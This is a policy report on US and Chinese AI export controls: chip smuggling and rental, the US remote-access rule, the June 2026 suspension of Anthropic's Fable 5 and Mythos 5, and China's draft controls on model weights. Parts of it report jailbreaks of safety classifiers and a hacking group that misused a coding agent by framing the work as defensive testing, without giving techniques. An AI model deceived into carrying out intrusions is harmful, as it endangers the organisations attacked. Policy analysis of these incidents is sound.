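The controls have probably done least against specific military uses, because an army that needs a few hundred chips can take them from a national stock of nearly two million. Yet Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said in October 2023 that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications", according to BIS.

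### Smuggled and rented chips

A US investigation made public in December 2025 broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Gomes notes that the smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going.

In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia. They allege that the group diverted many of the servers to China and used dummy machines to deceive inspectors.

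Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators discover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total, including undetected shipments, was 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. The low end would be about a fifth and the high end well over half, if Epoch's figure for chips that China bought legally or made itself is right.

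An earlier estimate, in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), was lower. It put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, and their share of China's training compute at between 1 and 40 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch's covers an additional year and uses evidence that emerged later.

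Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

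A Chinese company that can't buy an American chip may also try to have its own design made abroad by hiding who the customer is. CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was under investigation for its role in making chips that ended up with Huawei.

These leaks are serious, but smugglers would have to increase their shipments as fast as the market grows to keep supplying the same share of the world's new computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

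#### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent restricted computing power instead of smuggling chips. According to Gupta and colleagues, the Financial Times found in 2023 that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under US sanctions, were using Nvidia A100s through the cloud company AI-Galaxy. BIS did not ban such rentals in general at first. Its May 2025 guidance, according to Mondaq, told suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use.

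*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese companies use only part of this supply, but the total is more than four times what China had acquired. Estimates of China's computing power that count only chips inside the country therefore overstate how effective the controls were.

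Nvidia also tried to limit rentals. In early November 2026 it told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. The article also reports that investigators had recently found B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

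### Whether better software makes up for fewer chips

Gupta and colleagues argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware limits fail to achieve their aim because engineers keep getting more out of permitted chips. Their examples include the H20s used for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. Nvidia's driver software stopped these gaming cards from exchanging data directly, so they worked poorly together on large models. In 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp. published a modified driver that removed the restriction, which let anyone with enough gaming cards build a better cluster without buying new chips.

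They understate the H20's disadvantage by describing it as having three-quarters of the H100's performance. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15 per cent of the H100's, and the disadvantage is greatest in training.

Hunyuan-Large was also a modest training run. It uses 52 billion weights per token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation this comes to

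6 × (52 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 17 times as much computing power as Tencent used for Hunyuan-Large a few months later. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need 45 times as much as Hunyuan-Large. Finishing it in about three months would take 30,000 H100s or some 200,000 H20s. The H20s would also use far more electricity and be much harder to coordinate.

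The reply that scale still matters is therefore persuasive for frontier training, especially since American developers can use the same efficient methods. Gupta and colleagues are more convincing about older AI capabilities, for which a country's existing chips may be enough.

The claim that companies will keep designing chips just below any limit has held up well. Nvidia designed both the H800 and the H20 this way. In January 2026, however, BIS seems to have fitted the limit to an existing chip. It set the limit at 21,000 TPP, just above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X, and named the MI325X as an example of a chip that exporters could now apply to sell.

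### The remote-access rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 is the first US export rule to restrict rented computing power directly. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent. BIS reviews applications case by case.

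The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips that such customers can use. The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review (2026). That many H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about a megawatt before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

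An operator can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. BIS also counts "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network and function as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese video company. This gives the customer access to 47 million TPP, almost four times the limit. The operator must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or risk losing access to new chips. It would also need authorisation if it started with only European customers and later switched to the Chinese one, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips.

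Whether the operator needs a licence can depend on how the customer uses the chips. If the video company uses them only to choose which videos to show each viewer, the operator can report the arrangement to BIS and needs no licence under this part of the rule, but this exception doesn't apply if the company also uses them to generate videos. The same chips can do both, so BIS depends on the operator to know what its customer is running.

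#### Checking the customer's customers

Chip suppliers must now collect information about who rents the chips and who owns those companies. If the data centre's operator can't or won't provide it, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight point out that a non-Chinese customer can also trigger the rule by training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. This makes it harder to use a Singaporean start-up as a front, but it also means that a server maker in Texas must find out what its customer's customer plans to do with a model.

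The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports include the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP), final destination and parent companies of everyone involved (National Law Review, 2026). They would make it easier to notice if 85,000 chips went missing.

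BIS will need cooperation from these countries. If a country tolerates evasion, Commerce says it may restrict imports from that country or put organisations there on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures.

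One gap is computing power rented from data centres in the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover it, because the rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could still try to rent there, subject to other US restrictions and the provider's policies. American authorities can at least inspect the data centre and order it to cut the customer off.

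#### Doubts about legal authority

BIS may lack the power to enforce the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new powers. That bill would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

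BIS's position is strongest for new chips, because a supplier still ships a physical product and BIS has long refused such shipments over what the recipient would do with them. It is weaker for chips already in a Malaysian data centre, where the only thing that changes is who sends them work.

BIS also claims that the October 2023 rule already banned some rentals. It now reads the rule's phrase "for an entity" to include any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Many operators had understood such rentals to be legal, and BIS waited three years to say so explicitly that they were not.

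A foreign operator that doubts that the rule is valid still has good reason to obey, because it will want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. BIS can refuse those shipments without having to prove that rented computing is an export.

### What the threshold allows

The 12-million-TPP limit affects training and running a model very differently. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes

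10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time, but the model would still be long out of date before it was finished.

Memory is the main constraint on running a model. The limit of 12 million TPP allows 757 H100s, which have 60.6 terabytes of memory in total. That is enough for 21 copies of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The chips also need working memory for every conversation in progress, so fewer copies fit in practice. If each copy gets five servers with 40 chips in total, which leaves 400 gigabytes of working memory per copy, the operator can run 18 copies.

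Chips with more memory allow more copies for the same TPP.

| Chip | Most chips within the limit | Total memory | Copies that fit, before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 60.6 TB | 21 |
| Nvidia B300 | 222 | 63.9 TB | 22 |
| Nvidia H200 | 757 | 106.7 TB | 38 |
| AMD MI325X | 573 | 146.7 TB | 52 |

The compact version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot AI released needs only three H100 servers, so the H100s within the limit could run 31 copies. On the same rough assumptions as before, they would produce about 31 billion tokens a day, enough to keep some 7,000 AI agents working around the clock. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of 40 unrelated data centres, as long as it wasn't the main customer of any of them and BIS did not consider them linked. That would give it 30,000 chips, enough to run 280,000 agents. Those chips would be nearly useless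 for training one frontier model, because training needs fast links between chips and these would be spread across 40 data centres.

The limit still allows smaller training runs. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At that rate, 757 chips could repeat that training in five months. They could also fine-tune a much larger open model in days.

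The rule restricts frontier training on rented chips much more than running finished models. It also limits services with many users, since 31 billion tokens a day would serve only about three million people using 10,000 tokens each. But it won't stop a hacking group or an intelligence agency from running a model whose weights it already has. To prevent that, BIS would have to lower the limit below 24 H100s (about 380,000 TPP), and suppliers would have to investigate almost every small business that rents AI chips abroad.

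## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models

Limits on chips can't keep a small group from running a dangerous model, so a government that fears a particular capability has to restrict the model itself. The US Commerce Department tried this in June 2026 by using export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers within hours, and the version it sold to the public stayed off for more than two weeks.

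### From release to shutdown and back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These partners used it to repair their own systems under Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Japan, Germany and India, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. The same day President Trump issued an executive order on a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

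A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend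 access* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June. The letter, signed by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, as the R Street Institute recounts, but Anthropic's other models kept running.

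In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique.

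| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. In the second half of July, National Law Review still described the model as available only to approved US institutions. Commerce had lifted the controls by then, so this limit apparently depended on an understanding between Anthropic and the government rather than on the letters.

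### Cutting off access without moving a file

The weights of both models stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. A control on weights, such as the unenforced ECCN 4E091, would not have affected ordinary users. Unless it exempted staff, as ECCN 4E091 largely did, it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

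A developer can quickly cut off access to a closed model because every request passes through computers that it or its cloud partners run. It can withdraw the model by changing the software that accepts requests, without having to find copies or get help from another government. Anthropic did this in less than seven hours. Meta could not do the same after Llama leaked because people were already running the file on their own machines.

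The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The shutdown shows that a closed model has such a chokepoint, at least while its weights stay on a few companies' servers. The Commerce Department could use it because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American orders, but would have had no such power over Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

Limiting access to the people the order allowed was much harder. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, so a company can block most requests from a particular country, but it doesn't reveal citizenship. Under the order, Anthropic had to refuse a German engineer in Chicago but could serve an American in Berlin. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security specialists, points out that a service with hundreds of millions of users can't sort them by citizenship without identifying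 each one. Business customers make this harder still, since a law firm's software may pass on questions from people Anthropic has never dealt with.

Anthropic could have set up passport checks, but not in one evening. Even a good check would have allowed many violations. If 100 million foreigners tried to use the model and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have made 100,000 unlicensed exports.

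The second letter avoided the problem by listing who could use Mythos 5 instead of who could not. Checking a hundred known organisations is manageable, and the waiver for their foreign employees meant Anthropic did not have to check individual nationalities. But the list excluded everyone else, including defenders in allied countries. An access control can therefore be fairly precise for a specialised model with few customers. For a mass-market product, the episode shows only that a government can have the model switched off. Anthropic shut out all its customers rather than checking nationalities, so the episode provides no evidence of how well such checks would work against the resellers and false accounts that Chinese developers have used.

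### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. To use either power against Anthropic's customers, Commerce had to treat the model as an item it could control and access to the model as an export, and Mayer Brown calls both positions novel.

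The models counted as technology under the EAR only if they were needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce's letter did not identify such an item. The weights are the easiest part of a model to classify as technology, but the customers never received them.

BIS had also taken the opposite view of remote access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no software or technology. Companies had relied on this advice to build cloud services, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. The pending Remote Access Security Act also implied that BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

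Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers foreigners inside the United States. For them, the order depended on the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the network's design.

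Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's answer is an analogy to object code. A determined engineer can reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because companies have distilled models on an industrial scale. Distillation on that scale might justify treating millions of systematic queries as a release, but it would hardly justify treating a Canadian lawyer's request to summarise a contract as one.

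Rozenshtein raises another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who asks an American model for missile-guidance code. This theory works even if access to a model isn't an export, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the order covered every answer, not only the dangerous ones to which the theory applies. Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

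Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software. This argument is more plausible under the government's own theory that answering questions releases a model, because Anthropic would then have already released Fable 5 to nearly anyone who signed up. Without that theory, the exemption seems a poor fit, since Anthropic had published only a service. The government could respond that the exemption requires unrestricted availability, and that Anthropic refused to serve customers in China.

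#### A worldwide order based on a rule about a few countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for such a broad licence requirement. The order left Americans free to use the models, and an American can email answers to Beijing just as someone in Canada can. This weakens an argument Commerce might make, that the order had to cover all foreigners to stop answers from being passed on.

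Section 4817 also requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed this process and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

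Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said this was because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. That may be a sufficient explanation for section 744.22, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817's own process applied.

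No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and so may data centres that want to challenge the November rule on renting chips.

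The government has other ways to act that would be harder to challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control-list entry with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which models it covered. Congress could also pass the remote-access bill. Both would be slower than a private letter, which partly explains why the government chose a letter.

### The security case for the order

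Spies and criminals can do a lot of damage with a model just by querying it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model by presenting it as defensive testing. They did not need the weights, and controls on weights or chips would not have stopped them.

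Sacks argued that the Amazon jailbreak was serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that government evaluators, including CAISI, assess frontier models themselves. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

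Anthropic disputes this. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. When it gave the same tasks to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the order kept nothing from foreign hackers that they couldn't get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon, which had the report, could repeat the comparison.

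The government had a better argument for the order than the Amazon demonstration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so someone who found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, would get something close to Mythos 5 from a public website. Anthropic says that nobody had found one for Fable 5, but that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. A government could reasonably prefer not to wait. But this argument applies equally to American users, whom the order exempted, and to the version of Fable 5 that Commerce allowed back on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it doesn't rule out other jailbreaks, and it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

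The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report summarised by the AI news site AI Catalog. That would be a stronger reason to act quickly, since Mythos has fewer safeguards. It would also suggest a narrower remedy, such as suspending Mythos while Anthropic checked its partners' accounts, and would not by itself explain an order against Fable 5.

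Some observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. A divided federal appeals court later sided with the Pentagon in the separate dispute over that label, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But within two weeks of the order, OpenAI was also limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This counts against the idea that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

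The order may have had more effect on developers than on hackers. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict their models if they bypassed the voluntary scheme. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research. If the aim was to make developers cooperate before release, the short shutdown achieved something a permanent control might not have.

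Critics mostly objected to the government's method. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight criticizes the government for bypassing its voluntary scheme ten days after creating it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has neither a trusted way to assess such risks nor proportionate remedies for them. A deadline for fixing the classifier would have been one such remedy. The fix took Anthropic about two weeks, and Fable 5 could have stayed online in the meantime with stricter limits on programming tasks. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models if a law sets out the process.

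### What the shutdown cost

According to Anthropic, the order forced it to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Americans also lost access, although they could legally use the model. Contracts for business software often promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows just under nine hours of interruption a year, so the eighteen-day interruption equalled about 49 years of that allowance. Most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and keep a lower-quality service, but companies that had designed products around Fable 5 had to rework them at short notice.

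Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it also counted as a foreign body under the order. Chatham House argues that cutting off allied institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a crisis caused or worsened by AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign customers also had no contractual remedy.

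At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France raised the matter over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that it would hurt American AI companies, as well as the economies that rely on them, if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Governments at the summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. It would protect allies from another sudden exclusion only if it bound the US government. It would also leave out most of the world, which Chatham House expects to increase fears of a widening gap in cybersecurity.

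CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, says the order hurt the people who defend computer systems and helped Chinese competitors. The first claim is well founded, because Glasswing partners wanted Mythos for the hardest security work, where open models are furthest behind, and had no equivalent while it was unavailable.

The second claim is plausible but hard to verify. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 a month later. National Law Review tells companies that such models are cheaper, can be downloaded, and can't be switched off by Washington, but carry their own legal risks. Chinese open models were already popular before June, so their later success doesn't show how many customers the order drove away. Eighteen days is also too short for most large companies to change suppliers. A longer ban, or a second one, would better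 show whether the United States can sustain such a control without losing its foreign customers.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, to build enough computing capacity to run models themselves, and to keep open-weight models in reserve. The guarantees would have to come from the US government, because no contract with Anthropic can bind the Commerce Department. A country can do the other two on its own, using Chinese weights if it has the chips to run them. Each time the US government cuts off a closed American model, it therefore gives foreign buyers another reason to want open weights, which it can't recall.

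## China's 2026 draft controls on model weights

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and their government has proposed requiring them to get a licence before they do so. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The ministries had apparently not finalised the changes by early December, but exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement.

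### Prohibited and restricted technologies

The list is called the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Commerce Ministry has revised it regularly since 2001, in recent years mostly to cover industries that China dominates. In July 2025 it added battery-making technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, interprets the addition as a sign that China is confident that it leads the world in these technologies.

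Of the 23 AI entries, six are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the main entries, as described by Akin and in National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted (licence needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the largest or best models |
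| Hacking | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Agents | High-performance agents meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, tool use and teamwork between agents, above set thresholds |
| Hardware | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
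| Media and language | Certain fake-media detectors for China's cross-border data security | Other detectors, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages |

The draft covers know-how more than goods. A Chinese company would need a licence to export its methods for designing an advanced AI chip, but not to sell the finished chip. For leading models, the controlled "core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. The US rule of January 2025 added only finished weights to the control list.

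### Which models would need a licence

Press accounts differ on how the draft's criteria for restricting a model combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes restricted models as those trained on important data that also either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. By that account, a company could freely export a three-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages. Shivam treats the training data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control.

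The Chinese text supports Shivam. As Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, important data has an entry of its own, and the exclusions in that entry don't protect a model that another entry covers. The entry on leading models sets three alternative tests. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that quotes the draft in Chinese, also concludes that any one of the three is enough. A model therefore needs a licence if it meets at least one of these conditions:

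- its developer trained it on important data and no exclusion applies;
- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is in the global top ten at the time of export.

Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The control can apply even if the raw data stays in China. A company that trains a model on such data in Shanghai and sends only the weights to a customer in Dubai may still need a licence.

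One exclusion covers important data that is lawfully available to the public. Another applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the developer has taken safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data and has not substantially advanced core research in the field the data came from. If officials count by tokens, the limit for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be 15 billion tokens of important data, roughly the text of 100,000 long books.

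The compute test doesn't yet catch any models. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. The parameter test catches four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers short of chips favour models that, like Kimi K3, use few of their weights for each token. This keeps training compute low, so parameter count is a better guide to Chinese models than training compute. However, developers can easily avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

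The ranking test is much harder to apply. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others", as judged by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms in China or abroad. The draft doesn't name the rankings that count. Even if only one organisation published a top ten for each of the five named measures, up to 50 models could qualify, some of them small and cheap.

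A threshold based on rankings adjusts as models improve, unlike a fixed number of operations. A model can drop out of the top ten when better ones appear, and its developer can then export it freely if it meets none of the other conditions. But a model has no public ranking on the day it launches. On a literal reading, the test would therefore apply to companies that sell online access first and publish the weights later, but not to those that publish the weights at launch.

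### What counts as an export

According to the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson, the controls apply if restricted technology leaves China. Under that test, if a Brazilian bank wants to use a restricted Chinese model, the controls apply only if the weights are transferred out of China.

| What the Chinese developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets the bank query the model in China through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
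| Puts a "lightweight" version on the bank's phones or laptops | Not an export of the model |
| Copies the weights to its own cloud in São Paulo | An export; may get an automatic licence |
| Installs the weights in the bank's data centre | An export; needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which would be automatic |
| Points the bank to weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

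The service a customer sees therefore doesn't reliably show whether the controls apply. As National Law Review points out, moving the weights to a foreign server needs separate analysis even if users there get only API access. The draft also doesn't define "lightweight", so a developer can't be sure how far it must shrink a model before putting it on a customer's device. The ministry's assurance about online access covers restricted models and doesn't mention prohibited ones.

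The US order to Anthropic, by contrast, treated queries from foreigners as exports. China's approach lets its companies keep earning money from foreign users without checking each user's nationality, but it also lets foreign developers collect the models' answers and train on them.

Chinese companies are short of chips, which gives developers a reason to move weights abroad and serve foreign users from there. The proposed automatic licence would let them do this on their own overseas clouds, but it doesn't clearly cover clouds owned by others, such as Amazon Web Services, which already offers Z.ai's models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, warned that compliance could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable models. American rules can also apply to the same project. If a Chinese developer rents 3,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a restricted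 model, it may need a Chinese licence for the weights, while the data centre's supplier or operator needs an American one for the chips.

### Open releases, automatic licences and registration

The draft excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. National Law Review explains that this exclusion doesn't cover a new model's first release, because the model isn't public until then. The developer of a restricted model would therefore need permission before publishing it, whereas the US rule of 2025 let developers avoid the control by publishing.

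The ministry proposes to give that permission automatically, in most cases as soon as the developer files ("即报即出"). The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, contract chipmaking abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Companies exporting other restricted technologies must get a letter of intent from the government before serious negotiations, and then a licence. How automatic licences would work is still undefined, and Colville considers it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Automatic licences wouldn't be available for prohibited technology, so nobody could lawfully publish a model trained on core data.

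Even an automatic licence would give the state advance notice of each major release, which it doesn't have now. Officials could later stop granting licences automatically but keep the requirement to obtain one.

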